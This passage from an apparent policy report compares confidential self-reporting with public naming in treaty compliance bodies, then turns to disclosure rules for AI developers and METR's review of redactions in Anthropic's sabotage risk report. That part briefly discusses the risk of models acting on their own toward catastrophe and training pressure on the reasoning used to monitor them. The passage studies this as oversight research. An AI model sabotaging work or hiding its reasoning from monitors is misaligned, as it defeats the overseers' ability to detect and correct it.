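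Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, extended the analysis to four regional organisations, including the European Union and the African Union. Information about procedure and results again affected confidence, but a wider range of qualities mattered for global organisations than for regional ones. More qualities also mattered in the Philippines and the United States than in Germany and South Africa. A single average for "the public" therefore hides differences between countries, which is a problem for a committee that has to satisfy people in many of them.

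### What secrecy costs

In those surveys, everyone outside the control group read something good about an organisation, so the results cannot show how much secrecy harms it. An experiment in Germany in July 2017 tested both openness and secrecy. Researchers asked 2,575 people to judge an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia. Half judged a trade agreement and the rest an environmental one. Within each group, everyone read about the same likely benefit and drawback.

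A third of the people in each half read nothing about the negotiations. Another third read that every proposal had gone online immediately. The rest read that the public had no access until the results appeared online at the end. The table shows the estimated share of each group that viewed the agreement favourably.

| Agreement | Nothing said about the talks | Open talks | Secret talks |
|---|---|---|---|
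| Trade | 44% | 56% | 36% |
| Environment | 76% | 76% | 57% |

Support for the environmental agreement was already high and openness did not raise it, but secrecy lowered it by about 19 percentage points. If people judge committees the same way, opening an environmental committee's meetings would mainly prevent a loss of trust. People who thought they benefited from globalisation reacted almost as negatively to secret talks as those who did not, so fear of losing out personally was probably not the only reason for the reaction.

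Publishing the outcome was not enough to prevent the damage, since the group that read about secret talks also read that the outcome went online afterwards. But that group read no explanation of why the negotiators had agreed to it, so this result is compatible with the finding from schools that reasons given afterwards can make up for a closed meeting.

People may also tolerate secrecy if they hear a good reason. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick (2023) asked American adults about secret talks on security and economic agreements, and varied the government's justification. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but considered it more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

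The ozone committee gave two reasons for turning away an environmental group in 1995, and Myrick's respondents would probably have accepted the one about confidential information. It is less clear whether they would have accepted the other, that delegates would speak less frankly. The public tends to accept privacy when a delegate needs it to work out a realistic plan, but not when the delegate wants to hide a failure from voters, and outsiders may be unable to tell which is happening. A committee could reduce the suspicion by stating why it closed each session, which the Kyoto branch did not do in its reports on Liechtenstein.

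### How much procedure matters to the losing side

Most compliance committee findings are unfavorable to some government. In *The effect of unfavorable decisions*, Dotzauer tested whether a better procedure makes people accept such decisions. He described a hypothetical investment dispute to 3,917 people in Germany, France and the United States. The winner was either a foreign company suing the participant's own government or a company from the participant's country suing a foreign government. He also varied whether arbitrators, an international investment court or a domestic court decided the case.

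People considered the procedure less legitimate after a ruling against their own country, whichever body had made the ruling. They still considered both kinds of court more legitimate than arbitration. The experiment did not vary openness separately, and courts differ from arbitrators in many other ways, such as how their members are chosen. It therefore supports procedural reform in general, and shows that people still resent losing when the procedure is good.

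In related experiments, Dotzauer (*Does Institutional Design Matter for the Legitimacy of ISDS?*) found that Germans and French people were much more sceptical of investor-state cases than Americans were, and that confidence was fragile when a foreign company sued the participant's own country. Similarly, the EU praised the Aarhus committee's transparency while resisting findings that would have changed EU law.

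Openness may nevertheless help a committee withstand criticism. Ghassim's *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* reports a worldwide survey experiment on whether organisations gain public support by defending themselves or reforming. Neither increased support on its own, but they generally cancelled out the effect of criticism from governments and protesters. That effect was limited to begin with and varied by organisation. If the pattern holds for committees, a public case file would be most useful when a government accuses the committee of unfairness, because the committee could point people to the evidence.

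### From citizens to officials and governments

Some newer research considers what an open institution chooses to publish. Kalaycı, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment at a Turkish university during the Covid-19 pandemic. They varied whether voluntarily released information was favourable or unfavourable and what it was compared with, and measured whether people considered the source unbiased and trustworthy. The study concerns places where authorities are weakly accountable and often release information selectively. People there depend on an institution to do its job and to report truthfully how well it did.

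Selective disclosure is less of a risk when a treaty specifies what a committee must publish. The Aarhus committee has to release everything outside a short list of exceptions, including complaints it later rejects. The ozone secretariat has more discretion over whether to name a party with unexplained figures, so outsiders have more reason to wonder why it names one country and not another.

Citizens are the wrong audience for many committees. Most people have never heard of the ozone committee, and its work depends on environment ministries, customs officials and treaty specialists. Reading that the UN meets in public may change the mind of someone who knows little about the UN, but an ambassador would already know this. Governments' confidence also has more immediate consequences than the public's, because governments decide whether to fund a committee, answer its letters and endorse its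 findings.

Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021), in *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, surveyed 860 members of elites in several countries and sectors between 2017 and 2019 about three international organisations. A survey can show whether people who consider an organisation open also tend to trust it, but officials who already trust an organisation may be readier to call it open. Testing whether openness produced the trust would take an experiment.

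*Show me what you've got* reports an experiment with 932 Finnish central government officials on how disclosure rules affect decisions about foreign aid. It cites earlier research suggesting that transparency makes those who govern more cautious about risk and money. *Public opinion and international organizations*, a 2025 overview, cites work by Park and Kim on how transparency affects the conduct of international officials when the media and the public are paying attention. Both studies examine how officials behave when others can see their work, but a committee also needs to know whether openness makes governments trust it more.

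Governments' choices are rougher evidence of whether openness builds trust. Canada and the United States repeatedly sought open trade hearings, while China and India refused them, and only ten parties have joined the Mauritius Convention on transparency in investor-state arbitration. More governments would probably have asked for openness if it reliably made them trust a body more. But a refusal is weak evidence of distrust, because a government might trust an open committee and still prefer a closed one when its own conduct is being examined.

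The survey experiments also measure immediate reactions to a short text. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure in real life would have a larger effect than reading one sentence. That may be true of the IMF, which is often in the news, but few people would encounter a compliance committee's openness at all. Even the WTO's open hearings drew few viewers.

### Objections that open hearings cannot answer

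Legal critics of environmental compliance procedures often begin with consent. In *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy*, Fitzmaurice uses the legal scholar Rüdiger Wolfrum's distinction between legitimacy based on consent, on fair procedure and on results. A government normally consents to a treaty once, and the meeting of the parties then creates a compliance procedure by its own decisions, usually under a treaty clause that allows this. The government may therefore face rules that its parliament never separately approved.

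Scholars disagree about how serious a problem this is. Some regard the meeting of the parties as a partly independent institution with its own powers, which makes the original consent seem weak. Others see it as a regular diplomatic conference that governments still control. Fitzmaurice thinks it can be either, depending on the subject and on whether governments must approve a decision before it binds them. She accepts the general consent given in the treaty as a basis for compliance procedures, alongside transparency and public participation, which she considers pivotal.

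Openness does little to satisfy a government that believes an international body has acted without its consent. Canada won its Kyoto Protocol case after a public hearing, but still objected that the enforcement branch had exceeded its authority.

Poor results can also weaken legitimacy, according to *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy*. Outsiders can follow the Aarhus committee's cases online, including those that have waited years for a decision, so its openness also makes its backlog visible. The committee could shorten these delays with more staff but not with more webcasts.

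## Confidential self-reporting compared with public naming

An open committee may earn people's trust without changing what any government does. To change conduct, a committee has to learn about breaches and give governments a reason to end them. Confidential self-reporting mainly helps the committee learn about breaches, and public naming mainly gives governments a reason to stop, but each practice can interfere with the other.

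### The choice to admit or hide a breach

Confidentiality makes it easier for a government to report a failure early, while it is still simple to fix, and ask for help. Public naming gives governments more reason to comply, because if a country is named for breaking a treaty, other governments may stop trusting its promises, banks may treat it as a risk, and voters or unions may demand change. But once a government has broken the rules, the same consequences give it a stronger reason to hide the breach.

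A government's decision whether to report its own breach depends heavily on how likely someone else is to discover it. Suppose a government caught hiding a breach loses 100, counting repairs, embarrassment and reduced trade. If the chance of detection is 40 per cent, its expected loss from hiding the breach is 40. When admissions are confidential, the government loses only 20 by admitting the breach, mostly for repairs, so it comes forward. If the committee names every government in breach, including those that report themselves, the government might lose 50 by admitting the breach, so it keeps quiet. These numbers are invented. The table repeats the comparison for two other chances of detection.

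| Chance of detection | Expected cost of hiding | If admitting costs 20 | If admitting costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Hides | Hides |
| 40% | 40 | Admits | Hides |
| 80% | 80 | Admits | Admits |

When the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the government hides the breach whether or not the committee names governments publicly, and at 80 per cent it admits the breach either way. Public naming changes its decision only at 40 per cent, where it would admit the breach to a confidential committee but not to a public one. A committee with good independent monitoring can therefore name governments without losing many reports, while one that relies on self-reporting risks losing more.

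Naming may still be worth a lost admission if it prevents the breach. A government deciding whether to break the rules expects to admit the breach or hide it, whichever brings the smaller expected loss. At a 40 per cent chance of detection, naming raises that loss from 20 to 40. A government that would gain 30 from the breach therefore breaks the rules under confidentiality but obeys them under naming. At a 10 per cent chance, naming adds no deterrence, because the government would hide the breach under either system, with an expected loss of 10.

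Public naming cannot deter breaches by a government that miscounted its imports or could not afford inspectors, so it can only discourage that government from admitting them. Offering assistance can offset this effect. Assistance worth 15 would reduce the government's net loss for a public admission from 50 to 35, which is less than its expected loss from hiding the breach.

### Public lists of countries weak on terrorist financing

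The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of 39 members, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors rate each country's laws and how well they work. The country can discuss a draft, and the final report is public. The political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk on her book *The Bankers Blacklist* that a country with too many failing ratings becomes eligible for a public list and gets time to improve. If it does too little, FATF lists it and describes what it must fix.

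Most listed countries are on the "grey list", which imposes no formal restrictions. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks do the enforcing. Regulators fine banks that fail to check risky customers, and banks use the list to decide which customers are risky. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and its own banks then press the government to change the law.

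Morse compared how quickly countries adopted strong laws against terrorist financing. After 60 months, almost all the countries listed by FATF had one, against about 25 per cent of unlisted countries. Selection does not easily explain the gap, because in 2009 none of the listed countries had a strong law, while about 20 per cent of the countries that FATF never listed did. However, the listed countries had the most left to fix, and FATF had told them what to do to get off the list. Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. Morse reports fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after countries adopted strong laws, but says she cannot show that the laws were the cause.

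It is harder to establish whether listing drives money away. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) compared money flows around each grey-listing with what economic conditions would have predicted. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden break when FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. A country's long-standing weaknesses would not normally cause a sudden drop on that date, so the public label itself probably had an effect.

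Other results are less clear, and Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that estimates depend on which countries researchers include. An estimated 14 per cent fall in bank lending came from a sample of only ten of the 47 listed countries, those with complete economic data. With all 47 included, the estimated fall is about 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that listed governments change their laws is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lose money. Officials may act because they expect a loss, whether or not it would happen.

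Where listing does reduce a country's inflows, they recover only partly after FATF removes it from the list. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. A country may therefore keep receiving less money after it has fixed its laws, as would a country that FATF had listed by mistake. This is a good reason to check the facts privately before publishing a name.

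### Government reports and union complaints

The International Labour Organization (ILO) publishes findings about its members but has little power to punish them. Its Committee of Experts, a group of 20 jurists, sends governments a questionnaire every three years about the fundamental labour conventions they have ratified. It can ask a government for clarification before it publishes its observations. Delegates then discuss some of the cases at the ILO's annual conference.

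Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg (2021), in *Compliance without coercion*, studied this reporting from 1989 to 2011 and found that it led to lasting improvements in labour rights, especially where restrictions had been severe. The effect was stronger in democracies and in countries with more resources or more labour organisations. It was no stronger when the ILO also actively shamed the government, so publishing an assessment may be enough.

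The ILO does not choose its targets at random and might have picked governments that were about to reform. Koliev and colleagues tested for this and for existing trends, and concluded that neither explained the improvement. Their tests could only account for what they could measure, so they could still have mistaken a reform already planned in private for an effect of the report.

Ma (2025), in *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, compared the Committee of Experts with another ILO body, the Committee on Freedom of Association, which takes complaints from unions, employers and campaign groups about any member, even one that has not ratified the relevant conventions. Ma collected records on 177 countries from 1985 to 2012, including more than 1,500 information requests from the experts and more than 3,000 complaints. He used an index of 37 possible violations to separate changes in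 the law from changes in how governments and employers treated workers.

Monitoring based on complaints improved both the law and the treatment of workers, while monitoring based on governments' own reports improved only the law. Ma argues that a government's report mostly describes the law, whereas a union can report that the police arrested its organisers. A committee that relies on confidential admissions might therefore hear about more problems but miss the worst ones. Accepting complaints as well would raise the chance of detection, which persuades a government to come forward in the worked example.

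Both committees belong to the ILO, so differences between organisations cannot explain Ma's result. But unions may complain most after an unusually bad year, and conditions might then have improved without the committee. The index also draws on the ILO's own reports, along with American government and trade union sources, so a country's score could rise partly because a case had closed and the ILO had stopped writing about it.

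The ILO is about to let governments read each other's reports once the experts have examined them, unless a report is marked as restricted. According to the ILO's *The Future of Reporting*, governments have no regular reports to file in 2026. If reports become vaguer after the change, or if governments restrict most of them, that would be unusually direct evidence that having an audience makes governments less frank.

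### Self-reports on torture

Governments that have joined the United Nations Convention against Torture must report on their own compliance. Their reports and the reviewing committee's conclusions are public. Simmons and Creamer (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter*, link this process to less torture and ill-treatment. They attribute the effect largely to domestic politics, in which local groups send the committee their own accounts, newspapers cover the review and legislators take up the issue.

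*Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) found that governments were more likely to submit reports if they were committed to human rights, had capable institutions and had neighbours that reported. Many of the governments that reported would probably have treated prisoners better anyway, so a simple comparison with those that did not report would exaggerate the benefit of reporting.

The torture committee's record supports self-reporting but not confidentiality, because the benefit seems to come from people in the reporting country reading the documents. The research on the ILO and FATF did not compare private admissions with public ones. The claim that confidentiality reveals more problems therefore rests mostly on theory and on cases like the ozone self-submissions, in which governments also had money at stake.

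### When naming fails or backfires

Public naming has a less encouraging record on human rights. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* examined how campaign groups, the news media and international organisations publicised abuses in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. After the publicity, governments reduced some abuses but continued or even increased others. One reason is that governments can end some kinds of abuse more easily than others. For example, a president may be able to change an election law in a month but need years to control a violent police force.

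These results do not prove that publicity made things worse. Critics pay most attention to governments whose conduct is bad or deteriorating, and some of those governments would have become more abusive anyway.

The effect of public naming also depends on who does it. In 2014 the American senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China wanted to rename the American embassy's street in Beijing after Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets. Rochelle Terman recounts the episode in Public Seminar and argues that shaming often provokes this kind of defiance and can worsen abuses. Condemning a rival is easy and can be popular at home, while criticizing an ally is more effective but puts a useful relationship at risk. She writes in UChicago News' *When does shaming work* that shaming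 is therefore most common where it is least likely to help.

If Terman is right, studies that average over all public criticism may underestimate what an impartial committee could achieve, because so much of the criticism comes from rivals. But a committee that acts on a complaint from a rival state may seem to be acting on that state's behalf. It would be harder to accuse the committee of this if residents had complained or the secretariat had referred the case.

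Snyder (2019) considers the evidence for shaming mixed and the theory behind it even weaker. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* is more positive. It reports a study of more than 400 actions by human rights organisations aimed at governments, which found that criticism could improve conduct if local organisations or other outside critics added to the pressure.

Research on formal findings is also more favourable. Schoner studied complaints that victims in repressive countries brought to United Nations human rights committees. The most severe physical abuses declined immediately after a committee confirmed a violation, and Schoner argues that decisions work when civil society groups publicise them. Victims could complain only about governments that had accepted the complaints procedure, so similar decisions might have less effect on other governments.

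Groups that publicise a case may be punished for it. According to PoliSciData, Christoph Steinert and Hannah Smidt argue that shaming based on complaints can help a government identify and repress its critics. Belarus dissolved an environmental group that had cases before the Aarhus committee. The worked example leaves out this harm, which falls on the informant rather than the state.

Surveys suggest that publicly naming a country can change opinion there. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, ran experiments with national samples of Americans on the Paris Agreement. Criticism from foreign countries increased support for complying, especially when the country had partly kept its promises. The experimental design avoids selection bias, but the researchers measured opinions, not emissions.

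UC San Diego Today's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes a survey of climate policy experts, 77 per cent of whom supported using the agreement's reporting system to compare countries publicly. Only 57 per cent expected naming to substantially affect their own country's policy. The experts most confident in naming tended to come from democracies with strong institutions. Their expectations fit the ILO results of Koliev and colleagues, since more people in a democracy can use a critical report against their government.

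### Private notice, a deadline, then publication

A committee can combine the two methods by first telling the government privately about a suspected breach, giving it a deadline to explain or correct the problem, and publishing the case only if the government fails to do so. FATF follows a version of this sequence, as did the Kyoto reviewers when they sent governments lists of possible problems.

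The notice changes the government's calculation because the committee already knows about the problem. In the worked example, suppose repairing the damage quickly costs 30 and the full penalty of 100 now follows only if the committee publishes the case. The government will make the repair if it has the money and staff. Otherwise, the threat will not produce the repair, and the committee has to offer help or more time.

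However, giving every government a second chance weakens the reason to come forward. A government that hides a breach now has only a 40 per cent chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 12. It would lose 20 by admitting the breach at once, so it does better to wait for the letter. The committee can correct this by treating governments that report themselves better than those it catches. For example, it might give governments that come forward a year of privacy but give those that hid a breach only a month, and publish a statement that they hid it. The Aarhus exception for self-reports is a partial version of this approach.

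The threat of publication matters most when the committee already has the evidence, the government can fix the problem in time, and someone who reads the published case can penalize the government. It is seldom the only threat; Mauritania, for example, also stood to lose its ozone funding. In Morse's account, bank lending to the Philippines changed little when FATF put the country on the grey list, then fell sharply as the listing continued and FATF threatened to move it to a more serious list. Turkey acted slowly even after FATF listed it, and changed its law after FATF threatened to suspend its membership.

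Researchers can easily miss cases where the threat of public naming works. A government that reforms before the deadline never appears on the list, so a study may count it among the unlisted countries and underestimate the threat's effect. A committee could help by publishing how many private notices it sends each year and how many governments correct the problem in time, and by releasing the names some years later.

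The private stage also gives a powerful government time to lobby against publication. The risk is greatest where the other parties must approve a finding before it is published, because the government can then bargain with them in private. A safer rule would make publication automatic at the deadline unless the committee grants an extension and later publishes its reasons. Under the Aarhus Convention, a government that gets the parties' vote on a finding postponed still cannot keep the finding secret.

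## Who may see secret information about AI models under rules made since 2023

The treaty bodies described so far handle production figures, trade data and evidence about weapons. A body overseeing advanced AI would also need information about the models themselves, which companies guard closely. No treaty yet settles who may see that information, but the European Union and several American states now have rules on what AI companies must publish and what they may tell officials in confidence.

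### What developers and governments keep secret

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The table lists the main kinds of secrets, the harm their release could cause, and related facts that are usually safe to publish.

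| Secret | Main harm if released | Usually safe to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Others run the model without safeguards | The model's release date and general abilities |
| Training methods and data | Competitors copy them | A summary of the data and the approach |
| Computing power used | Competitors work out how efficient the methods are | Whether the total passed a legal threshold |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Readers get instructions for causing harm | The risk tested and the overall result |
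| Security arrangements | Attackers learn where to strike | General standards, and old gaps after repair |
| Government and military uses | Adversaries learn about operations | The existence of most contracts |

The harm from releasing a model's weights depends on the model, and some companies publish theirs. Even when a model is dangerous, a regulator seldom needs a copy of the weights, because it can test the model on the developer's computers.

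A training method is harder to keep secret, since an engineer can remember it and use it at a new employer. Maienza writes in *Trade secrets in the AI era* that a system's competitive edge often lies in how the company trained it rather than in its source code. A secret method loses value as competitors catch up, so a company could often describe an old one without much loss.

Only some details of a test are safe to publish. If a developer tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the public can safely learn whether the model passed, but publishing its most useful answers could help someone make the weapon. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on them, even by accident.

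For security failures, the timing of disclosure matters most. In August 2026 the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a gap in the filters that stop its models from helping to build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Announcing the gap while it was open could have shown a malicious contractor where to ask for help. Disclosing it four months after it closed informed the public of the failure at much less risk.

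### What the European Union receives in confidence

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe how the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts more sensitive information to fewer readers. Authorities can see technical documentation, companies that build on a model receive the information they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

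The EU AI Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, requires everyone involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations and national security. It makes an exception for cases covered by the EU's trade secrets directive, such as a person revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Officials may request only the data they strictly need. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that protects it adequately.

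The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Madden explains in *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege* that the office may ask them for the documentation the act requires them to keep. The Commission can also demand access to a model to test it. Under the act's original timetable, its power to fine companies that refuse began in August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

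A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out what developers of the most advanced models should give the AI Office. A company that signs the code's safety chapter provides its full safety framework, meaning its procedures for managing severe risks. By the time it releases a model, it also provides a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It may black out parts of this report only if a national security law requires it.

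The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial and security details. The AI Office can compare a summary with the original, but other readers have to trust that the summary is fair. Meta, the owner of Facebook, refused to sign, so the AI Office must use its legal powers to get the same information.

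A company could still resist a request by claiming trade secrecy. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 ruling in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court considered such a claim in a competition case. The court asked whether disclosure was suitable, necessary and appropriate, and weighed the needs of the investigation against the company's interest in secrecy. A similar approach would work well for AI, because officials could get a test result they need without the company having to hand over its model's weights.

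The AI Office's powers may change. EU governments spent part of 2026 revising the AI Act and hoped to finish by 1 August. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a draft that would have restricted the office, so the details of its powers are worth checking against the current text.

### Redactions and incident reports in California and New York

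California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. But the law does not require anyone to compare the two versions. The attorney general could presumably seek the original in a lawsuit, since the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

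Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

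Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, so journalists cannot request them. From January 2027 the office will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents each year. The reporting rule covers so few companies that readers may often be able to guess which one was involved, as they could when a country had only one maker of an ozone-depleting chemical.

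The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign government could therefore steal a dangerous model, and the developer would have no duty under this provision to report the theft if no one had been hurt or killed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its redaction rule, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is almost identical to California's. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers could begin registering with the state in November. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

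| | EU act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| If people are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the unredacted risk report | The AI Office, from companies that signed the code | Nobody by right | Nobody by right |
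| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The two state laws differ in how freely officials can share reports. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security before sharing them. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, New York's officials may consider those risks but need not. Both states can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. New York would still receive a copy of each report, while California might receive nothing.

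California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a military contract could therefore keep information from the state. This may be unavoidable, but the public could not easily learn how often it happens.

### Attempts to override the state laws

A federal law could replace these rules, but Congress had not passed one by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts made without Congress. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House proposed a national standard in March. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules could override conflicting state laws. EPIC, a privacy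 group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democratic House member, is a more direct threat. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California and New York laws. An earlier draft from the same two members would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

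In November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. New York's 72-hour deadline might survive that test. It is less clear whether a court would find a state law more protective if it collects more reports than the federal law but keeps them secret, while the federal law publishes them. Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027, so the answer would affect at least three states.

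### Outsiders who read the unredacted report

An outside reviewer can compare a redacted report with the original, which the state laws do not provide for. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did this for Anthropic in 2025. The report it reviewed, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own.

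According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft of the report and a version with its proposed redactions on 20 August. Anthropic also provided an internal review and unpublished test data. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, asked for more detail on five subjects, and interviewed an employee who had not seen the company's answers.

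Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on four points:

- what kinds of information the company had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the published reasons for removing it
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any removed passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found that the redactions were small and each marked in place in the public version. The redactions covered details of how Anthropic filtered data, trained its models and did its research. METR agreed that these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and that publishing them would add little to transparency or safety.

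METR asked for a summary of one redacted argument, about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. The public version then said that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, but it left out the number. METR said this estimate and some details about another model were the only redacted material that mattered to its assessment.

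The review also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the written reasoning that people use to monitor a model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A reviewer who had only compared the two versions would probably have missed this.

### How much a reviewer's word is worth

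METR's statement is good evidence that the blacked-out passages contain what Anthropic says they contain, but weaker evidence that the whole report is right. METR could not directly verify the compute estimates and conducted only one of the employee interviews it wanted. It also depended on Anthropic to supply the documents, so it could not rule out that the full version also lacked something important.

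Anthropic had some control over what METR could publish. Under a non-disclosure agreement, the company checked the review before publication, and METR could not release the answers to its checklist. METR says Anthropic requested no changes and that the check was meant only to prevent leaks. But an earlier version of the review listed six significant issues, and the published one lists three. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, which is a benefit of reviewing a draft, but outsiders cannot read the earlier objections.

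Later reviews give some reason to think METR can be critical. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of models automating research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026), METR drew on five passages missing from the public version and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its original review beside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). This is better than publishing only the final version, because readers can see which criticisms changed.

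METR has used a shorter form of attestation for several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The companies chose which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. This protects METR's conclusions, but a company could still refuse to let METR publish the evidence behind an unwelcome conclusion.

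After METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, its employee Lucas Sato listed what the published evaluation left out, including details of OpenAI's checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He considered OpenAI's review of the text reasonable because METR had not intended the evaluation as "a robust formal oversight artifact". A treaty body conducting formal oversight would need a firmer right to publish.

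Outside reviews also depend on someone requesting them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of its risk reports. Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. METR did review two sections of that report in October and November. California and New York require large developers to state how much outside evaluators were involved, but do not require them to hire any.

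Each new reader of secret information is a new target for thieves. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Attackers would have reason to try much harder against a reviewer that held several competitors' secrets at once.

### Government testers and classified results

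A private reviewer cannot easily test what a model knows about nuclear weapons, because the correct answers are classified. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting in 2024. Government experts know which answers would help a bomb-maker, but they cannot fully explain this to a company whose staff lack security clearance.

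A partial solution is to turn the classified knowledge into something less sensitive. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the agency had given it a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and that it had used the list to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. This let the company act on the government's findings without reading the classified material behind them, though it had to trust that the list was complete.

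Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, often before release and by agreement with the developers. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so the public could learn what the models could do but not which company had made each one.

The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed in April 2024 to share information with the British institute. In November of that year they published joint tests of an Anthropic model, and in December they published joint tests of an OpenAI model. A wider network of government institutes has also run joint tests. Its founding members include Japan, Kenya and the EU but not China, and membership does not oblige a government to hand over results. Allies may exchange more through their intelligence services, but they do not publish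 what they share.

### International instruments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and binds only those that ratify. Countries outside Europe can join.

The convention's follow-up body is a Conference of the Parties, composed of government representatives. Each party must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies. The conference can exchange information, discuss how to interpret the text, help settle disputes and, where appropriate, hold public hearings. It has no power to inspect a company or demand a particular document.

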